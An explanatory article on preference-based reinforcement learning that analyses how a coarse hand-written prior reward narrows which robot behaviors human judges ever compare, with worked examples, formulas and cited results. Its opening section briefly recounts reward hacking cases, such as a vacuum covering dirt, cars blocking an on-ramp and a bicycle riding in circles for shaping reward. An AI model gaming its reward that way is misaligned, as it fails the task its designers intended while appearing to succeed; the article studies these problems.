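# How a coarse hand-written reward biases which behaviors preference learning sees

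## How are a hand-written reward and human comparisons combined?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an AI system from human comparisons. People watch two pieces of the system's behavior side by side and pick the better one, and a second program learns from their picks how to score behavior in general. The method suits tasks whose goal people can recognize when they see it but cannot write down as a formula. However, people can compare only what the system does. In robotics, engineers often start the training with a rough formula of their own, which then affects which behaviors people see. Language models are trained similarly, with the model's earlier training taking the place of the formula.

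In one task from Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that many researchers use as a test, a robot arm must press a button. Each complete attempt, called a trajectory, lasts 500 time steps, and the button's position changes between attempts. At every step, the program controlling the arm, called the agent, receives 39 numbers that describe the situation, including the position of the hand, the opening of the gripper and the position of the button. The agent then outputs an action, which is a small movement. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy and is usually a neural network.

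Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that lead to high totals more likely. Because the arm is never shown how to press a button and has only the reward to guide it, a great deal depends on the reward being right.

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, attribute most of the difficulty of writing a good reward function to four problems. First, an agent can collect reward without doing the task, like a robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt so that its camera no longer sees any. Second, the reward often has to guide the agent toward the goal (reward shaping) as well as define it, and it is difficult to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient, call for an infinite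 penalty, which standard algorithms cannot handle. Fourth, when several goals compete, the designer may not know how to weight them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of automated cars rewarded for the average speed of traffic. The cars can raise the average by blocking an on-ramp so that nobody else joins the highway. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) cites studies in which even experienced practitioners had the same difficulties.

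### Learning a reward from choices

People can compare behaviors instead of writing the formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this idea up to large neural networks, and later work mostly keeps its loop. For the button, the loop works as follows.

1. The arm acts under its current policy, and the computer stores the trajectories.
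2. The software cuts short stretches, or segments, from the stored trajectories and shows a person two of them as video clips. One such pair is a query.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the query drops out of the data.
4. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the segments people chose.
5. The arm trains on those scores as it would on any other reward. Its behavior changes, and the new behavior supplies the next pairs.

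In the 2017 experiments, people compared clips lasting one or two seconds. Contractors given a task description of one or two sentences took three to five seconds per query on average, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues also found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and *PrefO2O* (2026) says they are easier to give than demonstrations, which require someone to get each action right.

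To learn from choices, the reward model needs a link between scores and choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the score of the action $a_t$ in the situation $s_t$, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of these scores over a segment $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

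The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' total scores. Equal totals give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Adding the same constant to every step's score changes no prediction for clips of equal length, so comparisons between such clips cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

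Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in D}\Big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of answered queries. The label $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the judge chose the first segment, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie. Suppose the model gives a clip of the arm touching the button a 73% chance of being preferred to a clip of the arm waving. If the judge agrees, the query adds 0.31 to the loss. If the judge picks the waving arm, it adds 1.31, and training changes the scores more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Nine years later, *PrefO2O* uses the same formula and the same kind of loss for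 its reward model.

### Why start from a rough reward

The loop starts badly. A new policy is a network with random weights, and the arm it controls flails. One clip shows the hand jerking to the left of the button, the other shows it jerking upward, and a judge has no good reason to choose either. Whatever the answer, the reward model learns next to nothing about buttons. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, describe the problem in these terms: a random policy reaches few states and does nothing coherent, so the agent needs many queries before it makes any progress. (Their remedy is a warm-up phase in which the agent seeks out unfamiliar states before anyone judges it.)

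Wasted queries matter because human judgments take time. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, follow a common schedule for Meta-World, with 50 queries every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 queries over a run of 500,000 steps. At three to five seconds each, that is four to seven hours of judging for one run of one task. Longer clips take longer to judge. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, had people compare whole attempts by two-handed robots, and each judgment took 10 to 20 seconds. At that rate, 5,000 judgments would take 14 to 28 hours. Researchers also repeat each run many times to average out luck. Most of them therefore replace the person with a program that looks up the benchmark's own reward and prefers the segment with more of it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*,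 defend this practice because testing algorithms on real people is too slow. When Cao and colleagues used five volunteers, the budget was 400 queries. Learning from so few queries is still an open problem, according to *UBP2* (2026).

An engineer who cannot write the full reward can usually write a rough one, and a rough one is enough to stop the flailing. A reward that someone fixes before any human comparison is a prior reward, $r_0$. For manipulation tasks Cao and colleagues use, apart from a rescaling,

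$$r_0=-\lVert \text{hand}-\text{object}\rVert-\lVert \text{object}-\text{goal}\rVert$$

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. In the button task the object is the button and the goal is its pressed-in position. Say the hand is 30 cm from the button and the button has 5 cm to travel. The arm then receives −0.35 per step. With the hand at the button it receives −0.05, and with the button fully in, 0. Each movement toward the button raises the number, so the arm soon spends its time near the button, and the clips begin to show things a judge can rank, such as a touch against a near miss. Cao and colleagues name this as a benefit of the prior: goal-directed behavior early in training makes segments easier to evaluate.

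The formula is coarse, though. Of the 35 cm at stake in the example, 30 are for getting close, so an arm that hovers at the button and never pushes it still gets most of the available gain. The benchmark's own reward gives at most 2 points for getting close, and even those depend partly on the gripper's setting. It gives up to 8 more for pressing, but only once the hand is within 5 cm of the button. The coarse formula has no term for the gripper, speed, force, the path of the hand, or which part of the hand does the pushing. Only a person watching would care about some of these.

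Other priors are cruder. For a simulated two-legged walker, Cao and colleagues wrote one that scores how upright the torso is but not whether the walker moves forward. A more detailed formula can still encourage the wrong behavior. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) discusses a hammering task in which a reward with a heavy weight on the nail's position does best on task completion but may lead the robot to strike the nail with the handle.

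### Putting the two sources together

Human comparisons have to supply what the hand-written reward lacks. How to combine the two is an old question in robotics. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tested eight ways of merging a learned model of human feedback with a task's own reward. *OHP-RL* (2026) still lists reconciling human comparisons with a task reward among the key challenges. Most current systems use one of the four methods below, or a mixture of them.

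The reward can be **a fixed prior plus a learned residual**, $r_0+r'$, where $r'$ is a neural network trained to correct the hand-written $r_0$. Cao and colleagues put the whole sum into the Bradley-Terry formula, so $r'$ learns from the comparisons only what the prior gets wrong. Suppose $r_0$ totals −4 for a clip of the hand hovering at the button and −5 for a clip of the hand starting farther away and pressing it. While the residual is near zero, the sum favors hovering with 73% probability. When the judge picks the press, the loss is high, and training raises the residual for pressing or lowers it for hovering until the sum ranks the clips correctly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same sum but add a penalty that discourages corrections where the prior already agrees with the judge. Ni and colleagues also add a learned residual to a written reward, but they use AI models that can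 interpret video instead of human judges.

In a **weighted sum of two rewards**, the reward model learns from comparisons alone, and the designer then adds its weighted output to the task reward to get $r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\hat r$. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* for a robot that drives around obstacles. They fit the reward model to 350 queries, freeze it, and set $\lambda$ to 0.1 or 0.2. The designer has to choose $\lambda$, whereas in the residual method the comparisons determine the size of the correction, within any bounds the network has.

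One way to combine them is to train a policy on the hand-written reward first, then have people compare its behavior. Ding and colleagues trained each of their first policies for 20,000 episodes on the task reward, saved copies along the way, and kept only the copies that could complete the task. Judges chose the more human-like trajectory from each pair these copies produced. Further training used a weighted sum of the task reward and the reward learned from these choices.

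**Anchoring to a reference policy.** The agent trains on the learned reward but is penalized for straying from a fixed policy. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot policy that imitates human demonstrations and penalizes departures from it using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty preserves the robot's ability to do its original task while it adapts to people's preferences. A reference policy can also supply behavior for comparison. In the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, one trajectory in each pair normally comes from the reference policy and the other from the policy in training.

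In all these methods, people judge behavior that some policy has already produced. As Wirth and colleagues note, an algorithm gets feedback only on the pairs it explicitly asks about, and each term in the loss belongs to such a pair. Suppose a low guard stands in front of the button, so that the right way to press it is to lift the hand up and over. The hand then has to move away from the button for a second or two, which lowers $r_0$. Because $r_0$ steers what the arm tries, an arm trained on it from the start may spend nearly all its attempts pushing against the guard. People would then compare better and worse ways of pushing, and might never get to judge the motion that goes over the guard.

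## How does the hand-written reward decide which pairs people see?

Several pieces of software come between the hand-written reward and the judge, and each passes on only some of the behaviors it receives.

### From the formula to the screen

In the training procedure of Cao and colleagues, the hand-written reward influences which pairs people see through the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the learning algorithm reuses to improve the policy. The program saves every step the arm takes in this buffer, along with its reward (the prior $r_0$ plus the residual), and draws the pairs that people compare from it. After each round of answers, the program recomputes every reward in the buffer, which changes the scores of old behavior but adds no new behavior.

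At the start, the residual has no answers to learn from, so the prior mostly determines what the agent does. Cao and colleagues also leave out PEBBLE's warm-up phase. The prior keeps some influence later because they rescale it to a standard deviation of about 1 and cap the residual at 1 in either direction, so a correction can change the reward for a step by at most about one standard deviation of the prior. One of their results hints that a prior can also limit what an agent explores. When they learned the prior from recorded demonstrations instead of writing it by hand, the arm did slightly worse on the manipulation tasks. They attribute this partly to the policy keeping to the demonstrated trajectories and exploring less.

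The buffer holds only behavior the policy produced, and cutting that behavior into clips loses some of it. Lifting the hand over the guard takes about as long as a whole clip in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, so many clips would show only the first half of the motion, when the hand is moving away from the button. A selector then picks a few of the many possible pairs, and the judge may decline to compare some of those.

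A behavior that is absent at one link is absent at every later one, but a selector can show a rare behavior much more often than it occurs. Wirth and colleagues found that most methods explore only to learn how the environment responds, assuming this will also turn up enough of what the person cares about. They call getting a representative set of comparisons a key problem in the field.

### How rare a behavior becomes

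Cao and colleagues train the arm with soft actor-critic, as PEBBLE and many later systems do. This algorithm maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and a setting called the temperature, $\alpha$, fixes the size of the bonus. If nothing in the environment is random, an agent that has fully learned this objective produces trajectory $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\alpha}}$$

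where $R_i$ is the trajectory's total reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the corresponding rule for single actions.

Suppose the arm at the guarded button does one of three things. In behavior A it holds the hand against the guard, as near to the button as it can get. In B it slides the hand along the guard. In C it lifts the hand toward the top of the guard but does not yet get over. Let their totals under the prior be 4, 3 and 0. (Totals under a distance reward are negative, but adding the same constant to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

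At temperature 1, the three weights are $e^4=54.6$, $e^3=20.1$ and $e^0=1$, so C has probability 1/75.7, or 0.013. If the program draws both clips of a pair at random, the pair contains C and another behavior with probability 2 × 0.0132 × 0.9868, or 0.026, which is about 5 pairs in 200. At temperature 0.5, the weights are $e^8$, $e^6$ and 1, and the probability of C falls to 0.0003. The expected number of pairs with C falls to 0.12, and the chance that C appears in none of the 400 clips is about 89%.

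| Temperature | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected pairs of C with A or B, out of 200 | Chance that C never appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 7.8% | 29 | practically zero |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1.3% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% | 0.12 | 89% |

Doubling the prior has the same effect as halving the temperature, because only their ratio matters. Small differences per step also add up over a long attempt. A gap of 0.02 per step between two behaviors becomes 10 over 500 steps, which gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 1.

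The formula simplifies real training. It describes a finished policy, but queries begin when the policy is nearly random and may still do C by accident. It also treats each behavior as a single trajectory. If the arm has ten equally good ways of doing C and only one way each of doing A and B, the odds of C rise tenfold. The answers to queries also change the odds, because a residual that lowers the scores of A and B makes C relatively more likely. However, comparing A with B gives no direct information about how C should rank.

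At temperature 0.5, about 155 of the 200 pairs show A against A. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) describes this as a general tendency in systems that train a single policy. As the policy settles, the two clips in a pair look more alike, and people judge small differences inconsistently. So judges spend much of their time on near-identical clips, and some of their answers are noise.

### Choosing informative pairs

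Many systems select pairs by a rule rather than at random. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, drew many candidate pairs, and sent people the ones on which the models disagreed most. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues also tried favoring pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* that careful selection is worthwhile because a comparison yields at most one bit of information. Their method scores a pool of candidate queries and asks the most informative one.

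All of these rules rank candidates that already exist. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy stays fixed during a run of 500,000 steps, or 1,000 attempts at the button. At temperature 1, the buffer ends up with about 13 attempts of type C. A selector that rated C as uncertain could build dozens of queries from them, far more than random drawing would give. At temperature 0.5, the expected number of type C attempts is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance that the buffer contains none. In that case, no rule can select a clip of C to show people, even if the reward models disagree strongly about it.

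The more sophisticated selectors have helped less than one might expect, even with the behavior they can reach. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such rules often barely beat random choice. To explain why, they ran PEBBLE on a simple task in which a point moves across a square to a goal, and plotted the segments each selector chose. Both random choice and choice by disagreement often picked old segments from places the current policy no longer visited. People's answers about those segments may have improved the reward model overall, but they gave the agent little information about its current behavior.

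Hu and colleagues' remedy was to draw queries only from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Their full method also changes how the policy learns from the buffer and cuts each judged segment into many shorter training examples. With a program as the judge, it beat PEBBLE and a later variant of PEBBLE on six locomotion tasks and three Meta-World tasks. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer instead. They argue that searching the whole buffer finds high-reward behavior only by chance, so a limited number of answers is more useful when the queries show behavior close to the current policy's.

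This makes the selection even narrower. At temperature 1, ten attempts have an 88% chance of containing no C, although the whole run would contain about 13. On Cao and colleagues' schedule, the arm produces ten attempts between rounds of queries, so a behavior that appears once would be available for only one round.

Driss and colleagues object that drawing only on recent behavior creates blind spots in the preference model and can trap the agent in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. They train several different policies at once instead. Their results give the objection some support, but only when answers are very scarce. On a navigation task with four answers, Hu and colleagues' method scored −406 on average, against −324 for PEBBLE, which also draws on older behavior. With ten answers, Hu and colleagues' method did better, scoring −112 against PEBBLE's −165. A second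 maze task showed the same pattern, with PEBBLE scoring higher with up to 12 answers and lower with 16 or more. The scores vary a great deal from run to run and the two methods differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that narrow selection helps once the policy is already moving toward useful behavior.

### A prior that leaves the best policy alone

If the trouble starts with the prior, a better-behaved prior might avoid it. Reinforcement learning has a well-known recipe for a guiding reward that cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a task that already has a reward $R$ and add a second reward $F$ for each move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$:

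$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The function $\Phi$, called the potential, assigns a number to every situation, like height on a map. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that $R+F$ and $R$ have the same optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward guarantees this.

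Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the theorem with a bicycle. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To help, a designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle can gain 1 point per round trip forever by riding back and forth. Similarly, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point in 1998 because they rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each move forward, a move back loses those 3 points, and a round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did before the bonus was added.

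The proof is short. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected total the agent can still earn after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which breaks this total into the next reward and the best that can follow:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

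$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb E\big[R+\underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)}_{F}+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the reward $R+F$, and $Q^*-\Phi$ solves it. Adding $F$ therefore lowers the value of every action in a given situation by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change.

The guarantee is about the policy at the end of learning, but people answer queries along the way. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that adding a potential amounts to changing the agent's initial value estimates. It compares two agents that use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and corrects it after every step. One agent receives the extra reward $F$. The other does not, but its initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, both make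 identical corrections, and under nearly all common rules for choosing actions they behave identically. The potential therefore affects what the agent tries and for how long. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a potential also leaves a fully trained maximum-entropy policy unchanged, along with the trajectories it produces. Whether the agent does A, B or C, the terms of $F$ cancel in sequence over a long attempt, and the discounted total comes to about $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting situation. All three behaviors would earn the same, so an agent fully trained on $F$ alone would choose each a third of the time. A purely potential-based prior steers the agent only while it is still learning, which is also when people answer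 most of the queries.

A potential also affects how a preference model compares clips. A clip's total under $F$ depends on where the clip begins and ends, so a clip that approaches the button scores higher than one that moves away. Skalse and colleagues proved that adding a potential to the reward changes comparisons of such clips, but not comparisons of whole trajectories from a common start. The residual would have to learn to cancel this effect.

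The distance reward does not have this form, because it penalizes the arm for its distance at every step, whereas a potential-based reward depends only on changes in distance. Suppose the hand rests against the guard, 10 cm from the button, with 5 cm of button travel still to go. The arm then receives −0.15 per step. Going over the guard takes 50 steps, during which the hand is 20 cm farther away on average. Under $r_0$, the arm therefore loses 50 × 0.20 = 10 points compared with staying put, before the detour brings any gain. Under a potential-based reward where $\Phi$ is the negative distance and $\gamma$ is 1, the arm loses 0.20 points once when the hand moves 20 cm away and regains them when it returns.

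Like the judge, $r_0$ still ranks the complete detour first. An arm that stays at the guard for all 500 steps collects −75, while an arm that goes over, presses the button and keeps it pressed collects −17.5. But an arm that has tried only lifting its hand has incurred the loss without the later gain, and its clips come from the side of the guard away from the button.

Ng and colleagues describe how a designer could turn the distance into a potential. In one experiment Klassen presents, an agent crosses a grid in which moves succeed 80% of the time. Dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the steps remaining, and the potential is the negative of that estimate. But Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) write in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that this unbiased kind of shaping is "rarely used in practice", and that most applications rely on hand-designed rewards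 that may be biased.

### How shaping prunes the search

Gupta and colleagues set out to explain why such rewards work so well. Without guidance, even the best general exploration method may have to visit every situation at least once. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal at one end. A good hint about direction lets it search only one half of the maze instead of both.

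The formal version uses an exploration algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely visited situations, together with a rough estimate $\tilde V(s)$ of each situation's value. The estimate scales the bonus, so situations with low estimated value get a smaller one. It also caps the value the algorithm can assign to a situation at $\beta\tilde V(s)$, where $\beta\ge 1$ is a margin for error. The agent stops taking an action once it has tried it often enough to learn that even the capped value of what follows is lower than what it could get elsewhere. The search then also excludes every situation that the agent can reach only through such actions.

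The measure of success is regret, the total reward lost over $T$ attempts compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, the leading term in their bound is

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $H$ is the length of an attempt, $|A|$ the number of actions, $\tilde V_{\max}$ the largest estimate, and $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ the number of situations that survive the pruning. Removing half of them lowers this term by 29%, and removing 99% lowers it by nine tenths. In simulation the gain was largest in a corridor with the goal on one side of the start and many irrelevant squares on the other. In a corridor that led only one way, the estimate had little to rule out and helped less.

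This is a good argument for a prior, and it applies to human time as well as computing time, since nobody has to judge clips from the useless half of the maze. But the proof assumes that the true value of a situation never exceeds $\beta\tilde V(s)$. Suppose the prior puts the space above the guard at 2 and $\beta$ is 1.5. The algorithm will then never value that space at more than 3. If staying at the guard is worth 4, the agent stops going up, even if the true value up there is 8. Gupta and colleagues built the estimates for their simulations by scaling the true values, so the estimates always guided the agent in roughly the right direction. Very loose estimates still slowed learning, especially in corridors with few paths to the goal.

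When someone teaches a task by comparisons, nobody can check the assumption in advance, because the true values belong to the judge and whoever wrote the prior could not write them down. The agent also has less chance to recover from a mistake. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm has access to the task's real reward, so a single visit to a valuable situation is enough to register its reward. An agent that learns from people has to visit the situation, and a selector then has to pick that clip from the buffer before anyone can say it was better.

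## What does the reward model conclude about behavior nobody compared?

Suppose the arm at the guarded button never lifts its hand toward the top of the guard (behavior C), so no judge sees a clip of it. The reward model still gives C a score, because the learning algorithm needs a number for every step the arm might take. In the simplest version of the residual method, C keeps the score the hand-written prior gave it, no matter how many times judges compare A and B.

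### Why unseen behavior keeps its prior score

Cao and colleagues derive their method from Bayesian statistics. Before anyone answers a query, they assume that the true reward follows a normal distribution centered on $r_0$, with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable reward given the answers then comes from the residual $r'$ that minimizes

$$J(r')=\mathcal L(r_0+r')+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i r'(i)^2$$

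Here $\mathcal L$ is the same cross-entropy loss as before, and the sum penalizes large corrections. For now, let $r'$ be a table with a separate entry for each behavior $i$. Training changes each entry until the derivative of $J$ with respect to it is zero:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial r'(i)}=\sum_{q\,\ni\, i}\big(\hat P_q(i)-\mu_q(i)\big)+\frac{r'(i)}{\sigma^2}=0$$

The sum runs over the queries $q$ that include behavior $i$. $\hat P_q(i)$ is the predicted probability that the judge picks $i$, and $\mu_q(i)$ is 1 if the judge picked it and 0 otherwise. Each query therefore raises or lowers the entry by the size of the prediction error. No query includes C, so its sum is empty and only $r'(C)/\sigma^2$ remains, which is zero only when $r'(C)=0$.

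As before, let the prior scores of A, B and C be 4, 3 and 0. Suppose their true values to the judge are 0, 1 and 3, so the prior has the order backwards. People compare only A with B. With a true difference of 1, they pick B 73% of the time, while the prior predicts 27%. To match their answers, B's fitted score must be one point above A's instead of one point below, so the two corrections must differ by 2. The smallest such corrections are −1 for A and +1 for B.

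| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior score | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| True value to the judge | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Learned residual | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Fitted score | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Share of attempts under the prior, temperature 1 | 72% | 27% | 1.3% |
| Share of attempts under the fitted score | 27% | 72% | 1.3% |
| Share of attempts under the true values | 4% | 11% | 84% |

The agent moves from A to B, and C stays as rare as before. With a finite number of answers, the penalty leaves the corrections slightly too small. For 200 answers and $\sigma^2=1$, the fitted scores for A, B and C are 3.01, 3.99 and 0. Clearer answers about A and B can make C even rarer. If the judge picked B all 200 times, the scores would be about 1.3, 5.7 and 0, and the share of C would drop to 0.3%.

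Comparing A with B doesn't determine their average score, so the penalty keeps it at the prior's value of 3.5 by making the corrections sum to zero. The same holds for any group of behaviors that comparisons connect, directly or through a chain of other comparisons. Judges can change scores within such a group but not its average, so the prior alone determines how that average compares with everything outside the group.

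Adding just one kind of comparison, B against C, corrects the fitted scores in the example. People pick C 88% of the time, and the scores become 1, 2 and 4, so every difference between them is correct.

### What a neural network fills in

In practice, a reward model is a neural network that computes every behavior's score with the same weights, so an answer about A and B usually changes the score of C too. Whether C's score rises or falls depends on which feature of the clips the network uses to account for the answer.

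Cao and colleagues give their residual network the prior score $r_0$ as an extra input. Suppose the network learns a residual of $-2r_0$, which fits the judge's choice of B because B had a lower prior score than A. The fitted scores for A, B and C are then −4, −3 and 0, so C ranks highest. Now suppose the network instead learns a residual of twice the hand's sideways speed, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The scores are then 4, 5 and 0, and C ranks far below the others. Both networks predict the judge's choices between A and B equally well.

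Cao and colleagues attribute their method's success with a sign-reversed prior to a pattern like $-2r_0$. But adding that pattern to the prior would also give a score of +10 to a behavior the prior scored at −10, such as swinging the hand away from the table.

Some evidence suggests that extrapolation can be useful. Shin (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, selected queries from recorded behavior on related tasks and trained a policy without any new attempts in the environment. On tasks that Shin selected or designed as suitable for reward learning, agents could learn to do things the recordings did not explicitly show.

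### How far a capped residual can go

In their working system, Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with the cap of 1 in either direction, using the tanh function. Without the penalty, nothing pulls the residual for C back to zero, so its value depends on the network's initial weights and on what the network learned from other clips.

The cap also limits what judges can correct. Suppose the prior scores one step 2.5 points above another, and the judge prefers the lower one. The residual can take at most 1 point from the higher step and add at most 1 point to the lower, which leaves the wrong step ahead by at least half a point. For two clips of equal length, the residual can likewise close an average gap of at most 2 points per step. The Gaussian penalty sets no such limit, because enough answers will eventually outweigh it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a prior with a much larger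 spread than the residual would be "uncorrectable".

Whether the cap matters therefore depends on the scale of the prior. Cao and colleagues rescale every prior in their main text, but in their appendix they divide a prior by its standard deviation only if that exceeds 1, and they note that this step left all the reported experiments unchanged. In the button example, the distance prior runs from −0.35 to 0 per step. A residual of up to 1 can overturn any ordering within that range, so C's problem is a lack of comparisons, not the cap.

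Rescaling may not let the residual offset a large, rare bonus. Cao and colleagues illustrate their method with a prior that gives a car 10 points near the goal, −1 near an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. If we ignore the obstacles and the car spends 5% of its steps near the goal, the standard deviation is 2.2 and the rescaled bonus is 4.6, more than twice what the residual can offset. Judges who wanted the car to wait outside the goal area could not get the reward model to score waiting there higher than being near the goal. Rescaling can never solve this for a prior with only two values, because their standard deviation is at most half the gap between them, so the rescaled gap is always at least 2.

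### How much coverage is enough

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a fixed set of comparisons is enough to learn a good policy. Before training begins, people compare $N$ pairs of trajectories, each pair containing one trajectory from a distribution $\mu_0$ and one from a distribution $\mu_1$. The aim is to do nearly as well as a target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$, which may be the best possible policy.

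Their method keeps every reward function that fits the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one. It gives each policy the lowest score that any of these functions assigns it, then chooses the policy with the highest such score. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, the method measures each score relative to a reference distribution of trajectories, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$.

How well this works depends on coverage. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, and let $\Delta_r$ be the error of a candidate reward $r$ about the difference between two trajectories:

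$$\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)=\big[r^*(\tau^0)-r^*(\tau^1)\big]-\big[r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big]$$

Zhan and colleagues define the concentrability coefficient as

$$C_r=\max\Big\{0,\ \sup_{r}\frac{U(r)}{E(r)}\Big\}$$

Here $U(r)$ is the average of $\Delta_r$ when $\tau^0$ comes from the target policy and $\tau^1$ from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, so it measures how far $r$ underrates the target policy. $E(r)$ is the root mean square of $\Delta_r$ over pairs like those people compared, so it measures the typical error of $r$ on such pairs. The coefficient is large if some reward function fits the compared pairs well but still badly underrates the target policy. In the example with A, B and C, a table can match every comparison of A with B and assign any reward to C. The denominator is then zero, the coefficient is infinite, and the theory gives no guarantee for a target policy that does C.

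When the coefficient is finite, the learned policy falls short of the target by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal N$ measures the variety of reward functions under consideration. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the true reward is among the candidates. Four times as many queries halve the bound. The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little a nearly certain answer reveals about the size of a difference. If values can differ by up to 3 points, $\kappa$ is about 22 under the Bradley-Terry model, and for 10 points it is about 22,000. With factors like these, the bound is useful for seeing how the need for queries grows, but nobody could plan a budget with it.

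In the button example, the bound shows how much a strong prior can increase the number of queries needed. If the reward model can give any score to any trajectory, $C_r^2$ can be as large as the highest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data. For a target policy that always does C, this ratio is 76 at temperature 1 and about 3,400 at temperature 0.5. The bound then requires up to 76 or 3,400 times as many queries as it would if the data came from the target policy. Zhan and colleagues also proved a lower bound that grows with this ratio and shrinks with $N$ in nearly the same way, so no method can avoid this dependence in the worst case.

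Zhan and colleagues proved that when people compare whole trajectories, it is not enough for the data to contain each step of good behavior in some combination. Suppose the arm first either lifts its hand or keeps it down, and then either pushes forward or holds back. In half the recorded attempts it lifts and holds back, and in the other half it stays down and pushes. People rate the two equally. Lifting and pushing might each be worth 1 point, in which case the arm should do both, or each be worth −1, in which case it should do neither. People would give the same answers in both cases, even though each choice occurs in half the data. In the worst case, the loss in such situations stays above a fixed level however many queries people answer.

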